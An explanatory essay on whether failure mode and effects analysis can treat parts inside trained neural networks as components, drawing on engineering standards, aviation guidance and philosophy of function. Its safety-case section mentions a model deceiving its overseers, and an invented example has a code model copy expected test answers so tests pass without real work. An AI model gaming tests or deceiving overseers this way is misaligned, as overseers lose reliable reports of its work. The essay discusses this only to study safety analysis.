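# Failure mode and effects analysis inside trained neural networks: what could count as a component

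## What FMEA requires of a component

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to work out how each part of a system could fail and how that would affect the whole, usually before the system goes into service. For each part, they record in a table what it does, how it could fail to do it, and the causes and consequences of each failure. Then they decide which failures deserve a change to the design. Carmakers, space agencies, hospitals and makers of medical devices all use some version of this table.

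Researchers who work on AI safety have reason to want such a table for a trained neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, but it is unclear what the rows should be. The first column of an engineer's table lists parts such as pumps, valves and relays, which somebody designed to do particular jobs shown in the drawings. Nobody assigned jobs to the pieces inside a trained network, because a training procedure adjusted a very large set of numbers until the whole produced good outputs. Judging the candidates requires a fairly exact idea of what a row has to do, and the best way to get it is to look at how engineers fill in a row.

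### The worksheet

The US military wrote down the FMEA procedure in 1949, and NASA used it in the Apollo programme. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation put the chance of mission success so low that the agency turned away from numerical risk estimates and relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident of 1986. Ford brought the method to the car industry in the 1970s.

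Much of FMEA's vocabulary comes from the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis* (1980), better known as MIL-STD-1629A. The department cancelled the standard in 1998 and named no successor, but military and space contractors still use it. An engineer who follows it draws a block diagram showing which items in the system depend on which, then fills in one line of a worksheet for each failure mode of each item.

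The department illustrates its block diagrams with an air compressor. An electric motor drives it, and sensors for temperature and oil pressure can trigger an automatic shutdown. Suppose the shutdown works through a relay, an electrically operated switch that should open and cut the motor's current when a sensor detects a problem. The line for a relay that fails to open might look like this.

| Column | Entry |
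|---|---|
| Item | Shutdown relay in the motor's power supply |
| Function | Interrupt the motor current when the shutdown signal arrives |
| Failure mode | Contacts stay closed when the signal arrives |
| Cause | A current surge has welded the contacts, or the return spring has fatigued |
| Operating phase | Compressor running, temperature above its limit |
| Local effect | Current continues to flow through the relay |
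| Next higher effect | The motor keeps driving the compressor |
| System effect | The compressor overheats and is wrecked; people nearby may suffer severe injury |
| Detection | Temperature readout keeps climbing after the shutdown signal; no indication before that |
| Compensating provision | The operator cuts the main supply by hand |
| Severity | Category II, critical |

The three effect entries trace the failure upward through what the department calls indenture levels, the steps in breaking a system down from the whole to its simplest parts. Severity has four categories, from I (catastrophic, meaning death or loss of the weapon system) to IV (minor, meaning an unscheduled repair). The detection entry is hard to fill in for this row because a relay with welded contacts looks exactly like a healthy one while the compressor runs normally, so the failure can go unnoticed for months.

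Engineers choose the rows of an FMEA in different ways. In a hardware analysis, they take physical items from the drawings and usually work from the bottom up. In a functional analysis, they list the outputs that the system must deliver and work downward. The Department of Defense reserves the functional approach mainly for systems that are very complex or whose hardware items analysts cannot uniquely identify. The car industry also distinguishes design FMEA, whose rows are the components and assemblies of a product, from process FMEA, whose rows are the steps by which a factory makes it. One function in a process FMEA might be to weld a hinge bracket onto an armature, and that row would list the ways the welding step can fail. Some machine-learning teams have adopted process FMEA.

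NASA describes software FMEA as ordinary FMEA with software components in place of hardware ones. The Department of Defense excluded software from its FMEA standard, and engineers still dispute whether software can fail in the sense FMEA requires.

### Ranking the rows

A worksheet can run to hundreds of lines, and no team has time to fix everything on it. The traditional way to rank the lines is the risk priority number (RPN):

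RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The team rates each factor from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. A detection rating of 10 means the team has no check likely to catch the failure. If the team gives the relay 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 7 for detection, the risk priority number is 9 × 3 × 7 = 189, out of a possible 1,000.

Multiplying the three ratings gives them equal weight. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, compares a failure rated 10, 6 and 2 with one rated 2, 6 and 10. Both score 120, even though the first, with a severity of 10, threatens someone's life and the second is a blemish that customers hardly notice. A good check would probably catch the first failure, however. The multiplication is also doubtful because the ratings are only ranks, so an 8 is not necessarily twice as severe as a 4. The older car-industry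 method already required attention for any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its score (Quality Digest, 2020).

In 2019 the American and German car industries merged their separate handbooks and dropped the risk priority number. AIAG (2019), the American industry body, announced tables of "action priority" in its place. A team now looks up its three ratings in a table that gives most weight to severity, less to occurrence and least to detection, and finds a priority of high, medium or low. In Barsalou's pair, the life-threatening failure gets a high priority and the blemish a low one. The relay, at 9, 3 and 7, also gets a high priority. When the priority is high, the team must either improve the design or record why the present controls are enough. The priority is not meant to measure the risk itself. The change may not save much work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of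 ratings and found that teams acting on both high and medium priorities would face as many actions as teams acting on every risk priority number of 100 or more.

Where data on failure rates exist, the Department of Defense prescribes a different measure, the criticality number of a failure mode:

C_m = β · α · λ_p · t

λ_p is the part's failure rate and t is its operating time. The failure mode ratio, α, is the fraction of the part's failures that take this form. The factor β is the probability that the failure mode, if it occurs, leads to the loss described by its severity category.

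In the department's worked example, the part has a base rate of 0.10 failures per million hours. Multipliers for application (1.5), environment (40) and quality (1.2) raise λ_p to 7.2. Two of the part's failure modes are critical, with α values of 0.3 and 0.2. For both, β is 0.5 and the mission lasts one hour. Their criticality numbers, multiplied by a million for convenience, are 0.5 × 0.3 × 7.2 × 1 = 1.08 and 0.5 × 0.2 × 7.2 × 1 = 0.72. The sum, 1.80, is the item's criticality number for that severity category. The department advises engineers to use such numbers only to set relative priorities, because they depend partly on judgement.

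To use the formula, an engineer needs a failure rate and a list of failure modes for the part. The failure rate, λ_p, comes from records of many similar parts under similar conditions. The list must be complete, or the α values will not sum to one. The Reliability Analysis Center's 1991 handbook of failure-mode distributions lists three modes for relays: failing to trip (55 per cent of failures), tripping when they should not (26 per cent) and short circuits (19 per cent).

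### The logic beneath the form

The 2019 handbook also set an order of work. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), from the quality centre of the German car industry's association, lists its seven steps: planning, structure analysis, function analysis, failure analysis, risk analysis, optimisation and documentation. Failure analysis follows structure and function analysis because an analyst must know what a thing is and what it is for before saying how it fails.

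Luttermann, Baake and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Computation of Therapies Using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, wrote this structure out formally, so that a computer could use an FMEA to choose treatments for patients. The core of their model is a set C of components, a set F of functions and a set E of failures, with two relations between them:

- C2F ⊆ C × F, which assigns functions to components
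- F2E ⊆ F × E, which assigns failures to functions

They require every function to belong to exactly one component and every failure to exactly one function. A component may still have several functions or none, and a function may fail in several ways. Components, functions and failures each form a hierarchy, in which a component is part of at most one larger component. In their example, the tissue around the air sacs of the lung is a component of the respiratory system. Excess fluid in that tissue is a lower-level failure that causes a failure of gas exchange at the level above.

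Because the assignments are unique, an analyst can trace any failure to one function and then to the one component at fault. But uniqueness also means that a function three parts perform jointly has no row of its own at their level. The analyst has to assign it to a larger assembly that contains all three, or split it into sub-functions that each part performs alone.

Failure modes then come from functions by negation. Fakhravar (2020), in *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process*, a student research report, writes each function as a verb and a noun and denies the verb in various ways. For a smartphone whose function is to "display images", the phone may not display them at all, or something may interfere with the display. Other functions may decay with time, or the product may perform them only partly or incorrectly. The Department of Defense gives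 analysts a similar checklist:

- operating too early
- failing to operate when required
- operating intermittently
- failing to stop when required
- losing output
- delivering degraded output
- any other condition peculiar to the system

For the relay, the checklist yields failure modes such as contacts that open without a signal, contacts that stay closed, and contacts that chatter. Whether these count as failures depends on the entry in the function column. Closed contacts are a failure only after the shutdown signal has arrived, and only because the relay's job is to open. Luttermann and colleagues make this dependence explicit by attaching variables to each function and defining a failure as a variable above or below its normal range, which somebody has to supply.

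Whether a fault counts as a failure mode or a cause depends on the level of analysis. Fakhravar treats a damaged camera module as a failure mode when the item on the worksheet is the module, and as a cause when the item is the camera function. The failure modes on one worksheet therefore become causes on the worksheet one level up, which links the worksheets into a single chain from the smallest part to the whole system.

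When an analyst traces the effects of a failure, the Department of Defense also requires that the failure "be considered the only failure in the system". One reason for this assumption is the length of the table. A system of 1,000 items with three failure modes each needs 3,000 lines, whereas listing every pair of failures in different items would take about 4.5 million.

The department relaxes the rule in some cases. If a failure would be undetectable, the analyst must add a second one and see whether the two together are critical or catastrophic. For a safety device, the analyst must also assume that the emergency it guards against is happening. Both cases apply to the relay, since its welded contacts are undetectable and do harm only when the compressor is already overheating. Outside such cases, the analysis tends to miss combinations of failures, which Barsalou counts among the method's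 weaknesses. The rule works best where the failure of one part leaves the others working as before. Backups complicate the analysis, but a designer who adds one knows where it is and can enter it as a compensating provision.

### Five requirements

The question of what qualifies as an item rarely comes up with pumps and relays, and no standard quoted here lists the qualifications. The five requirements below are inferred from the method by asking which properties an item must have for each step to work. "Unit" means whatever is entered in the item column.

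1. An agreed boundary. Two analysts with the same system in front of them should list the same units. Otherwise their worksheets describe different systems, and neither can check the other's for gaps.
2. A stated function. Somebody must say what the unit is supposed to do before judging its behaviour, because its failure modes are denials of that statement.
3. A listable set of failure modes. The list may be long, but an analyst must be able to finish it. The α values in the criticality formula make no sense without a complete list.
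4. A traceable effect when the unit fails alone. The analyst must be able to follow the failure from the unit to the next level and on to the whole system while everything else works normally, with any backups known.
5. Stability over inputs and versions. The unit must remain the same item with the same function across the conditions of use and from one version of the system to the next. Failure rates from past experience depend on this, and so do the reusable "baseline" FMEAs from which VDA QMC advises companies to start new projects. After a redesign, the Department of Defense has engineers repeat the analysis for the redesigned portion, which works only if the rest has stayed as it was.

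Some of these requirements are more flexible than others. The existence of functional FMEA suggests that a vague physical boundary is tolerable as long as the outputs are clear. An item may also do different things in different phases of a mission, provided the analyst lists the phases. It is much harder to see how the method could work without a stated function, since every later column of the worksheet depends on it.

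### What a safety case would gain

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases are familiar in nuclear power and rail, and AI developers have begun to write them too. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, would like safety cases to cover misaligned behaviour, such as a model deceiving its overseers to pursue some other aim.

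Tests can show that a model did not behave in a misaligned way in the situations tested. To claim that every route to misaligned behaviour is covered, a developer must list the routes, give evidence that each is blocked, and give grounds for believing that the list is complete. Completeness needs separate support because even extensive evidence about the listed routes provides little information about any that are missing.

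A parts list would supply grounds of the required kind. The compressor's engineer can point to the drawings and argue that every part has its rows, so the worksheet already includes any breakdown that starts with the failure of a single part. It would still omit most combinations of failures, as well as cases where every part works as specified but the specification is wrong, which could well be the larger gap for an AI system. Even so, a parts list would give the developer a definite set of items to work through, and a critic could check it.

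### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A large model has many billions of weights, which are numbers that an algorithm repeatedly adjusts in small steps during training to improve the model's predictions. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. Activations are temporary numbers that the network computes from the weights and a particular input.

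A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position. A layer is a stage of processing that computes an update to these vectors and adds it. Large models have dozens of layers or more. Because each layer adds to a running total, its contribution remains available to all later layers.

Within a typical layer there are two kinds of machinery. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how relevant the earlier positions are, turns the results into proportions that sum to one, and adds in a mixture of information from those positions in those proportions. A layer runs many heads side by side. Neurons work on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, and contributes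 the result to the update. If x stands for the vectors entering the layer, and one leaves out some rescaling, then

y = x + head₁(x) + head₂(x) + … + headₙ(x)

output = y + neurons(y)

Engineers decide how many layers, heads and neurons a model has and how they connect, but not what any particular head or neuron will do. These units therefore begin with the boundary that an FMEA requires, but without an assigned function.

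To find out what a unit does, researchers often ablate it, which means removing or overwriting its part of the computation while the network runs and comparing the network's outputs with and without the change. They may set an attention head's output to zero, replace it with the head's average output over many inputs, or substitute the head's output on another input. Ablating one head and leaving the rest of the network alone is close to an experimental version of the single-failure rule, but it reproduces only part of the military checklist. Setting a head's output to zero corresponds to lost output. Simulating a head that passes on the wrong information, or the right information at the wrong moment, requires a different intervention, and to design it a researcher would need to know what the head was supposed to pass on.

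## Whether a part that nobody designed can fail

A part fails when it departs from its function, so a part without a function cannot fail, even if it causes harm when it runs. To list the failure modes of a learned part, we first need to know what could give it a function. Engineers argued over a simpler version of this problem when programs began to replace relays.

### The precedent of software

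Suppose a small program replaces the compressor's shutdown relay. Every ten seconds it reads the temperature, and it stops the motor if the reading is above 110 degrees. The programmer chose to store the reading in a format that holds whole numbers only up to 127, then wraps round to −128. When the compressor heats up gradually, some reading falls between 111 and 127 and the program stops the motor. If the temperature jumps from 105 to 135 between two readings, the program records −121 and the motor keeps running.

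A welded relay worked before it welded, but the program has not changed since its first day and will mishandle a leap to 135 every time. Engineers who deny that software has failure modes base their argument on this difference. They argue that the program follows its instructions exactly, and that the mistake is the programmer's and should be found before release. They also see no sense in a failure rate, because code does not deteriorate.

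Their opponents answer that the only test in FMEA is whether an item performs its function, and this program's function was to stop the motor. They can also give the program a failure rate. If one dangerous overheating in 1,000 comes on fast enough to skip the safe range, the program fails once in 1,000 demands. In a hotter plant, where one overheating in 50 is that fast, the same code fails twenty times as often. The rate therefore depends on both the program and its surroundings. This partly supports the sceptics, because failure records for relays carry over to similar plants, whereas the program's rate changes with the plant and drops to zero once somebody corrects the storage format.

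Practitioners of software FMEA went ahead without settling the dispute. They take a program module or one of its output values, suppose that the value is missing, late, stuck or wrong, and trace the effects. They do not need to explain how the value went wrong, but they need a written requirement for the module, because otherwise nobody could say which values are wrong. The method can evidently be used on parts that do not wear out, as long as somebody has stated their function.

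### Aviation's position on learned models

For conventional aircraft systems, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) attributes random failure only to hardware. It relies on disciplined development to keep software errors rare, and does not quantify software reliability. But in its draft guidance on machine learning, EASA asked applicants to perform an FMEA on the learned item, identify its failure modes and their rates, and use the results in the safety calculations for the whole system.

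In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a 2023 post to the System Safety mailing list, Ganesh Pai asked safety engineers for arguments about whether a machine-learning model has failure modes and failure rates. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, was preparing guidance called ARP6983 and could not agree on the question. Pai wrote that opinion had split just as it does over conventional software. He thought that EASA's acceptance of both concepts for models contradicted its position on software.

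The list's archive already contained one possible answer. In *Failure Modes in ML*, Jones (2019) responded to a taxonomy of machine-learning failures by remarking that learned models "are essentially programs", and that programs do not always behave as people expect or want. If that is right, Pai's complaint is hard to answer, because any reason for giving a model a failure rate also applies to the compressor program. The best defence of EASA is practical. A programmer who learns of the wrap-around error can remove it, whereas the developer of an image-recognition model expects some wrong answers to remain and usually cannot remove them one at a time. A rate is a natural way to summarise errors that will remain. But large conventional programs also ship with errors that nobody has found, so the difference is one of degree.

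EASA's final text of March 2024 is more cautious than the draft. For aircraft, EASA now asks applicants to identify failure modes, and the instruction to perform a full FMEA survives only for certain suppliers of services to air traffic management. The phrase "failure rates" has given way to the probability that each failure mode occurs. To estimate it, an applicant can measure the model's error on the data used to develop it and add an allowance for the generalisation gap, the extra error to expect on new data:

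expected error in service = error on development data + generalisation gap

EASA warns that these error rates are averages. A runway detector that is wrong on one image in 1,000 might be wrong on every image taken into a low sun, and the average would not show it. The agency also acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs further study.

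The standards committee has moved towards treating a trained model as software. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, states that a deployed model "is software" and is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. The same slides equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error. These statements are consistent if "correct" means "meets the threshold". A detector allowed to miss one runway in 1,000 would then still be correct when it misses one, and the miss would not be a failure of the software.

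ARP6983 is still a draft. Its first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee at the time aimed to publish in June 2026. The target on EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, is now 31 December 2026. The first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples and then freeze it. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for mid-2027. EASA has already included reinforcement learning in the proposed third issue of its own guidance.

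The committee's most useful idea for the item column is the "machine learning constituent", a set of one or more models and the data processing they need, which engineers treat as a single entity. It has an agreed boundary, and its function comes from the requirements of the surrounding aircraft system. The committee offers no similar way to define the parts inside that boundary. SAE International and EUROCAE note that engineers can trace conventional source code to functional requirements, while the low-level design that a machine develops in training "is not directly traceable to functional needs".

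### An attempt to divide the system further

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from the international standards bodies, divides an AI system into a model, which holds information about the application, and an algorithm, which uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. According to the report, engineers can often handle the algorithm under existing safety standards for software because it contains little knowledge of the application's goals, so only the model would need new treatment.

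Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, applied this division to a modified F-15 fighter that NASA flew in the early 2000s. A neural network helped to keep the aircraft under control after the loss of some of its control surfaces. A model of the aircraft and its environment passes information to an adaptive controller, which sends commands to the machinery that moves the surfaces. The controller is the only candidate for the "algorithm", the part that was supposed to be routine software. But it contains the neural network, embodies the application's goals, and can endanger the aircraft by issuing a wrong command, so it is the part that most needs a safety analysis.

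Ladkin also points out that TR 5469 never defines "model" or "algorithm". A related standard does define "machine learning algorithm", but as a procedure for determining a model's parameters from data, which is a different thing. Two analysts following the report could therefore draw the line between model and algorithm in different places. Ladkin accepts that the division suits some systems, such as theorem provers that call on specialised decision procedures, and his objection does not show that every division of an AI system must fail. It does show that a tidy block diagram in a standard is weak evidence of where the parts of a real system lie.

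In place of the diagram, Ladkin proposes assessing a model by three properties. It is precise if the questions it is given have determinate answers in the real world, accurate if its answers match the real ones, and traceable if it can produce, on request, a chain of reasoning that justifies its answers. A network that reads body scans is imprecise because "normal" anatomy has no sharp boundary, but it may still be accurate when judged against expert opinion and later outcomes. Ladkin thinks engineers doing a hazard analysis need to know which queries the rest of the system will send to the model and whether they can argue that the model answers them accurately.

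Accuracy in this sense requires a fairly settled notion of a right answer, but it does not require anything inside the model to have a function. Ladkin sets large language models aside. They would be hard to fit into his scheme, because many requests to a chatbot have no determinate right answer and so no determinate failure.

### Three accounts of function

Doctors call a heart that cannot pump defective, although nobody designed hearts, and philosophers have spent decades on what justifies this judgment. A learned part is a good test of their answers. Suppose a company trains a model to write programs and rewards it whenever a program passes a set of tests. One attention head happens to copy the expected answers from the test file to the place where the model is writing. The model then writes a program that prints those answers without computing anything, the tests pass, and training strengthens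 the head. The example is invented, but researchers have found models exploiting their rewards in similar ways.

If a part's function comes from its designer's intentions, this head has no function and cannot fail. The relay's job is to open because an engineer put it there to open, but the company's engineers wanted working programs and had no intentions about this head. A defender of the account can reply that intentions often give jobs to parts that no designer ever considers. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, produces thousands of instructions that no programmer has looked at, and each inherits a job from the source code behind it. But the instructions inherit those jobs because the compiler's makers built it to preserve the correspondence between source code and instructions, and a training procedure preserves nothing similar.

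An analyst could also assign the head a function after the fact by writing in the function column that it must not copy from test files. But the same head may usefully copy names and quotations in other tasks, and there is no design drawing to show that the prohibition belongs to this head rather than to a later part that uses its output.

Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975) defines a part's function without referring to a designer. The function is what the part contributes to some ability of the larger system that an investigator wants to explain. If the ability is passing the tests, the head's function is to deliver the answers. This definition suits experimenters because they can discover such functions by ablation. But if the head stops delivering the answers, it contributes something else, or nothing, and the definition provides no standard for calling that a malfunction.

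In 1993, Peter Godfrey-Smith suggested that a part malfunctions if it cannot do what other parts of its kind do to support the system. A heart can be compared with millions of others, but the model has only one head of this kind, and copies of the model on other servers contain identical heads. An analyst might instead compare the head with itself on different inputs. If it delivers the answers on 98 tasks in 100, the other two would count as malfunctions, even though the model might have written an honest program on those two.

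A better repair is to analyze the ability the company wanted, which is writing working programs, and count anything that detracts from it as a fault. This is close to a functional FMEA, with the standard taken from a specification of the whole system. The analyst must still show that the ability divides among the parts as the worksheet implies, and only experiments on the network can settle that.

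Larry Wright argued in *Functions* (1973) that a part has the function of doing something if it is there because it does that thing. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), tied function to lineage: hearts have the function of pumping because the pumping of earlier hearts helped to get hearts copied. On this historical, or "selected-effect", account, a heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping, so it can malfunction. But the account sets the wrong standard for the head. The head is as strong as it is because delivering answers earned reward, so it would count as working properly only when the model cheats. A worksheet built on this account would list "does not deliver the expected answers" as a failure mode for the safety team to prevent.

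It is fair to object that training is not selection. Millikan's lineages involve copying, whereas training usually adjusts a single set of weights in small steps and doesn't copy some heads in preference to others. Wright's looser formula fits training better, but Christopher Boorse showed in 1976 that it also counts effects that don't seem to be functions. He imagined a hose that leaks gas and knocks out the scientist who would have repaired it. The leak persists because it knocks him out, but knocking him out is hardly its function. Justin Garson has since defended a middle position, in which parts can acquire functions without being copied if they compete and some persist because of what they do, as connections between brain cells do. Training is at least similar, since it strengthens weights that raise the reward and weakens others.

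Some philosophers of AI accept the comparison. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that training on human feedback can give a language model's internal states functions that concern the world. They want to explain how a model's words could refer to things. The same reasoning is awkward for a safety analyst, because rewarding a model for cheating would confer functions just as well as rewarding it for honesty.

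Millikan's own theory may offer the best reply. A chameleon's skin can take on a pattern that no chameleon has had before. She holds that the new pattern still has the function of matching the background, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of producing matches. If the mechanism errs, the pattern is defective even though it is the first of its kind. The company built its training procedure to produce models that write working programs, so by the same reasoning, a head that helps a model cheat is a defective product of that procedure.

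This gives the verdict that a safety analyst wants, but it again takes the standard from the company's intentions, and that standard is the same for every head, neuron and weight, namely to help write working programs. An analyst who filled in the function column this way would write the same entry on every row. FMEA requires a statement of what this particular head was supposed to contribute, and neither the company's intention nor the training history contains that information. The history doesn't even settle whether the function should be worded as delivering the expected answer or delivering the correct answer, because the two were the same wherever the tests were right.

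### Functional insufficiency

The car industry can analyse such hazards without deciding whether any part has malfunctioned. Its older standard for electrical and electronic systems, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. Burton (2022) explains in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that a newer standard, ISO 21448, covers risks from functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse. A functional insufficiency is an inadequate specification of the intended function, or inadequate performance of it, when nothing has broken.

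Burton traces such a hazard through several steps. Suppose the training data for a car's camera system contains few pictures of people in dark clothing at dusk, so the model recognises them poorly. This weakness is the insufficiency. It does no harm until a triggering condition arises, such as a person in a black coat stepping into the road at dusk. The model overlooks the person. Later processing, perhaps a plausibility check, may catch the error. If it does not, the car fails to brake, and only this last event counts as a safety-related failure.

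Burton keeps the form of FMEA, with types of insufficiency as the failure modes. He traces them back to their causes in the data or the design of the model, and forward to the safety goal that they could violate. He defines the function as a contract under which the system's output must meet certain guarantees whenever its input meets certain assumptions. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to serve as a guarantee, so the developer has to define what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance the system must detect one, how much of the person can be hidden, and how many misses in a row the system can tolerate.

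Nobody can check the contract on every possible input, so the developer sets an acceptable rate of violations and measures the actual rate on a sample:

λ = (inputs that meet the assumptions but violate the guarantees) ÷ (inputs that meet the assumptions)

Reliability engineers use the same symbol for a part's failure rate, but here the rate depends heavily on the choice of inputs. Suppose a model misses 0.1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 4 per cent at night, and the car meets 95 per cent of its pedestrians by day. The true miss rate is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.295 per cent. A test set split evenly between day and night gives 2.05 per cent, about seven times too high, and one with 99 per cent daytime pictures gives 0.139 per cent, less than half the true rate. Burton accepts that no one can fully describe the inputs a car will meet, and that any such rate is therefore an approximation.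 The compressor program depended on its surroundings in the same way, but there were far fewer of them to consider.

With this approach, the analyst can record a hazard in the programming model without deciding whether the head has malfunctioned. If the contract requires programs that pass the company's tests, the cheating model fulfils it, and the insufficiency lies in the specification. If the contract also requires correct results on inputs that the tests omit, the cheating violates it. The analysis therefore depends on the contract, and somebody has to write one that is better than the reward. Burton calls the argument that the requirements are adequate an essential part of safety assurance, but he does not develop it in his paper.

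This approach also does not divide the model into parts. The worksheet lists the whole model as one item, and "overlooks people in dark clothing at dusk" describes a weakness without locating it. The developer can add data, add a plausibility check or ban driving at dusk, but cannot redesign one component and leave the rest alone. An analyst working from the compressor's drawings can claim to have finished, but a list of insufficiencies comes from testing, experience and imagination and has no clear end.

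## Which units published FMEAs of machine-learning systems have used

Engineers filled in FMEA worksheets for systems that contain trained networks while the standards committees were still arguing. The units they chose as rows are practical evidence about which units the method can use. This evidence is limited, because several of the analyses use invented ratings to illustrate a technique, and some use closely related methods with other names.

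### The whole model as one item

In *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI*, Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024) analysed a cruise control feature that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the car's speed to match. Their item is the sign-recognition system, treated as a black box that takes in camera images and outputs a speed limit and the distance to the point where it takes effect. Some cars already have such a feature, and drivers have complained of missed signs and of harsh braking when the system detects a limit that is too low, but the paper analyses it as if a team were designing it from scratch.

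The car industry's 2019 handbook lists seven ways a function can fail: no function, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, exceeding and delayed. Campean and colleagues found that the choice among them depends on the type of output. Distance is continuous, so the system can overestimate it, which counts as an exceeding function. A speed limit comes from a fixed set of values, so the exceeding and degraded types do not apply in the same way. Campean and colleagues classify a wrong speed limit as a partial function. They also added an eighth type, "early function", partly because different teams might otherwise classify the same premature output differently.

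One heading for all wrong values is rather coarse. A car that reads a speed limit of 30 as 50 may speed past a school, while one that reads 120 as 30 may brake hard on a motorway. Giving each error its own row is tedious but possible, since ten possible limits give 10 × 9 = 90 ways to mistake one for another.

Classifiers suit FMEA because their possible outputs are fixed in advance, so an analyst can list the wrong ones without looking inside the network. No comparable list exists for a chatbot that answers in free text. In 2019 Rick Salay, Michael Angus and Krzysztof Czarnecki designed an FMEA for classification. According to the survey *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), their method identifies failure modes and levels of risk in the perception models of self-driving cars.

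Hospitals have a version of FMEA for complicated treatments such as radiotherapy, in which the rows are the steps of a clinical workflow. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, applied it to a generic imaging workflow. A scanner produces an image, a model marks organs or possible tumours, physicians interpret the result, and the patient receives treatment. The model is one step among several. These are its rows, with ratings that the team chose for illustration:

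| Failure mode | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data transfer goes wrong | The network fails | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Data transfer goes wrong | The data is in the wrong format | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Model gives a wrong prediction | The hardware fails | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Model gives a wrong prediction | The model is not robust | 8 | 3 | 10 | 240 |
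| Model gives a wrong prediction | The input is unsuitable for the model | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |

A model is non-robust if small changes to its input can spoil its output. Mercolli and colleagues showed this in a network that outlines the liver in CT scans. It did well on ordinary test images, but its outlines got clearly worse when they added carefully designed noise that a person would hardly notice.

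One row of the published worksheet scores 240, and no other row scores above 120. That row covers everything training might have got wrong inside the network, so a clinic can tell from it that the model needs attention, but not which part to change.

The remedy therefore has to come from outside the model. Mercolli and colleagues drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back through its possible causes, and found that a faulty output leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also overlook the error. If the physicians' review lowered the detection rating from 10 to 2, for instance, the score would fall to 8 × 3 × 2 = 48. The team sees it as an advantage that the method works with any model, however fragile or opaque. That is reasonable where a specialist reviews every scan, but much less reassuring where the reviewers cannot judge the output or have too many outputs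 to review.

Treating the model as one item also leaves out harm that occurs when the model works as intended. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) address this problem in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*. They classify a component's outputs by whether engineers expected that kind of performance after validating the model and whether the output is accurate. This gives four "hazard contribution modes", which cover only outputs that can put the wider system in a dangerous state.

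Suppose a lane-keeping model estimates the distance to the edge of the lane. Its engineers call an estimate accurate if it is within 5 centimetres, the written requirement allows 20, and on a narrow road any error above 15 could put a wheel over the line. An error of 18 centimetres satisfies the requirement, so an ordinary FMEA would record no failure, but the car is in danger. (The numbers are invented.)

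Even an accurate output can be hazardous. In one of Smith and colleagues' examples, traces of old lane markings remain after roadworks, and the model correctly measures its distance from the wrong line. In another, an unmanned aircraft has learned from rewards that banking left is a good way to avoid a collision. It meets another aircraft head-on at short range, where the rules of the air require both to bank right.

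Smith and colleagues intend their modes to be used alongside FMEA, because a failure can occur without a hazard and vice versa. The modes are functional insufficiencies described at the component's output. Their causes, such as unbalanced training data or an objective that omits a safety limit, arise during the model's development. The analysis treats the network as a single item.

### An analysis with rows inside the network

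*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest attempt to go further. It adapts the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, for a project on an autonomous underwater vehicle that has to find its dock. In a HAZOP, analysts divide a plant into nodes and combine each node's attributes with guide words such as "no", "more" and "part of". They then work out the causes and consequences of each resulting deviation, such as "no flow". The guide words serve much the same purpose as the military checklist of failure modes.

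Qi and colleagues apply the method at three levels. Nodes at the system level include hardware and data transmission, and nodes at the life-cycle level include data collection and labelling. The lowest level is the inside of the model. If a network has up to five layers, each layer is a node. In a larger network, the analyst groups layers into functional blocks, which become the nodes. The vehicle finds its dock with YOLO, a widely used object-detection network whose inner nodes are "feature extracting" and "object detection".

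The published sample of the inner analysis covers feature extracting. Three of its six rows are roughly as follows.

| Deviation | Result | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise extracting | Wrong outputs | Too few layers | Use a deeper network |
| Wrong extracting | Loss of information from the image | Unsuitable settings in a pooling layer, which condenses the image | Choose another type of pooling, or do without it |
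| Wrong extracting | "Dying ReLU" | Learning rate too large | Choose a suitable learning rate |

These rows list items inside a trained network, and the items have boundaries. An analyst can find the layers in the architecture diagram, although two analysts might group them into blocks differently. The weak point is the function, because "extract features" does not specify which features the block should extract. One network might recognise the dock by its outline and another by the colour of the water around it, and the rows would be the same for both. Without a more specific function, an analyst can recognise "wrong extracting" mainly by the wrong outputs that follow, whereas an engineer can test a relay on a bench without starting the compressor.

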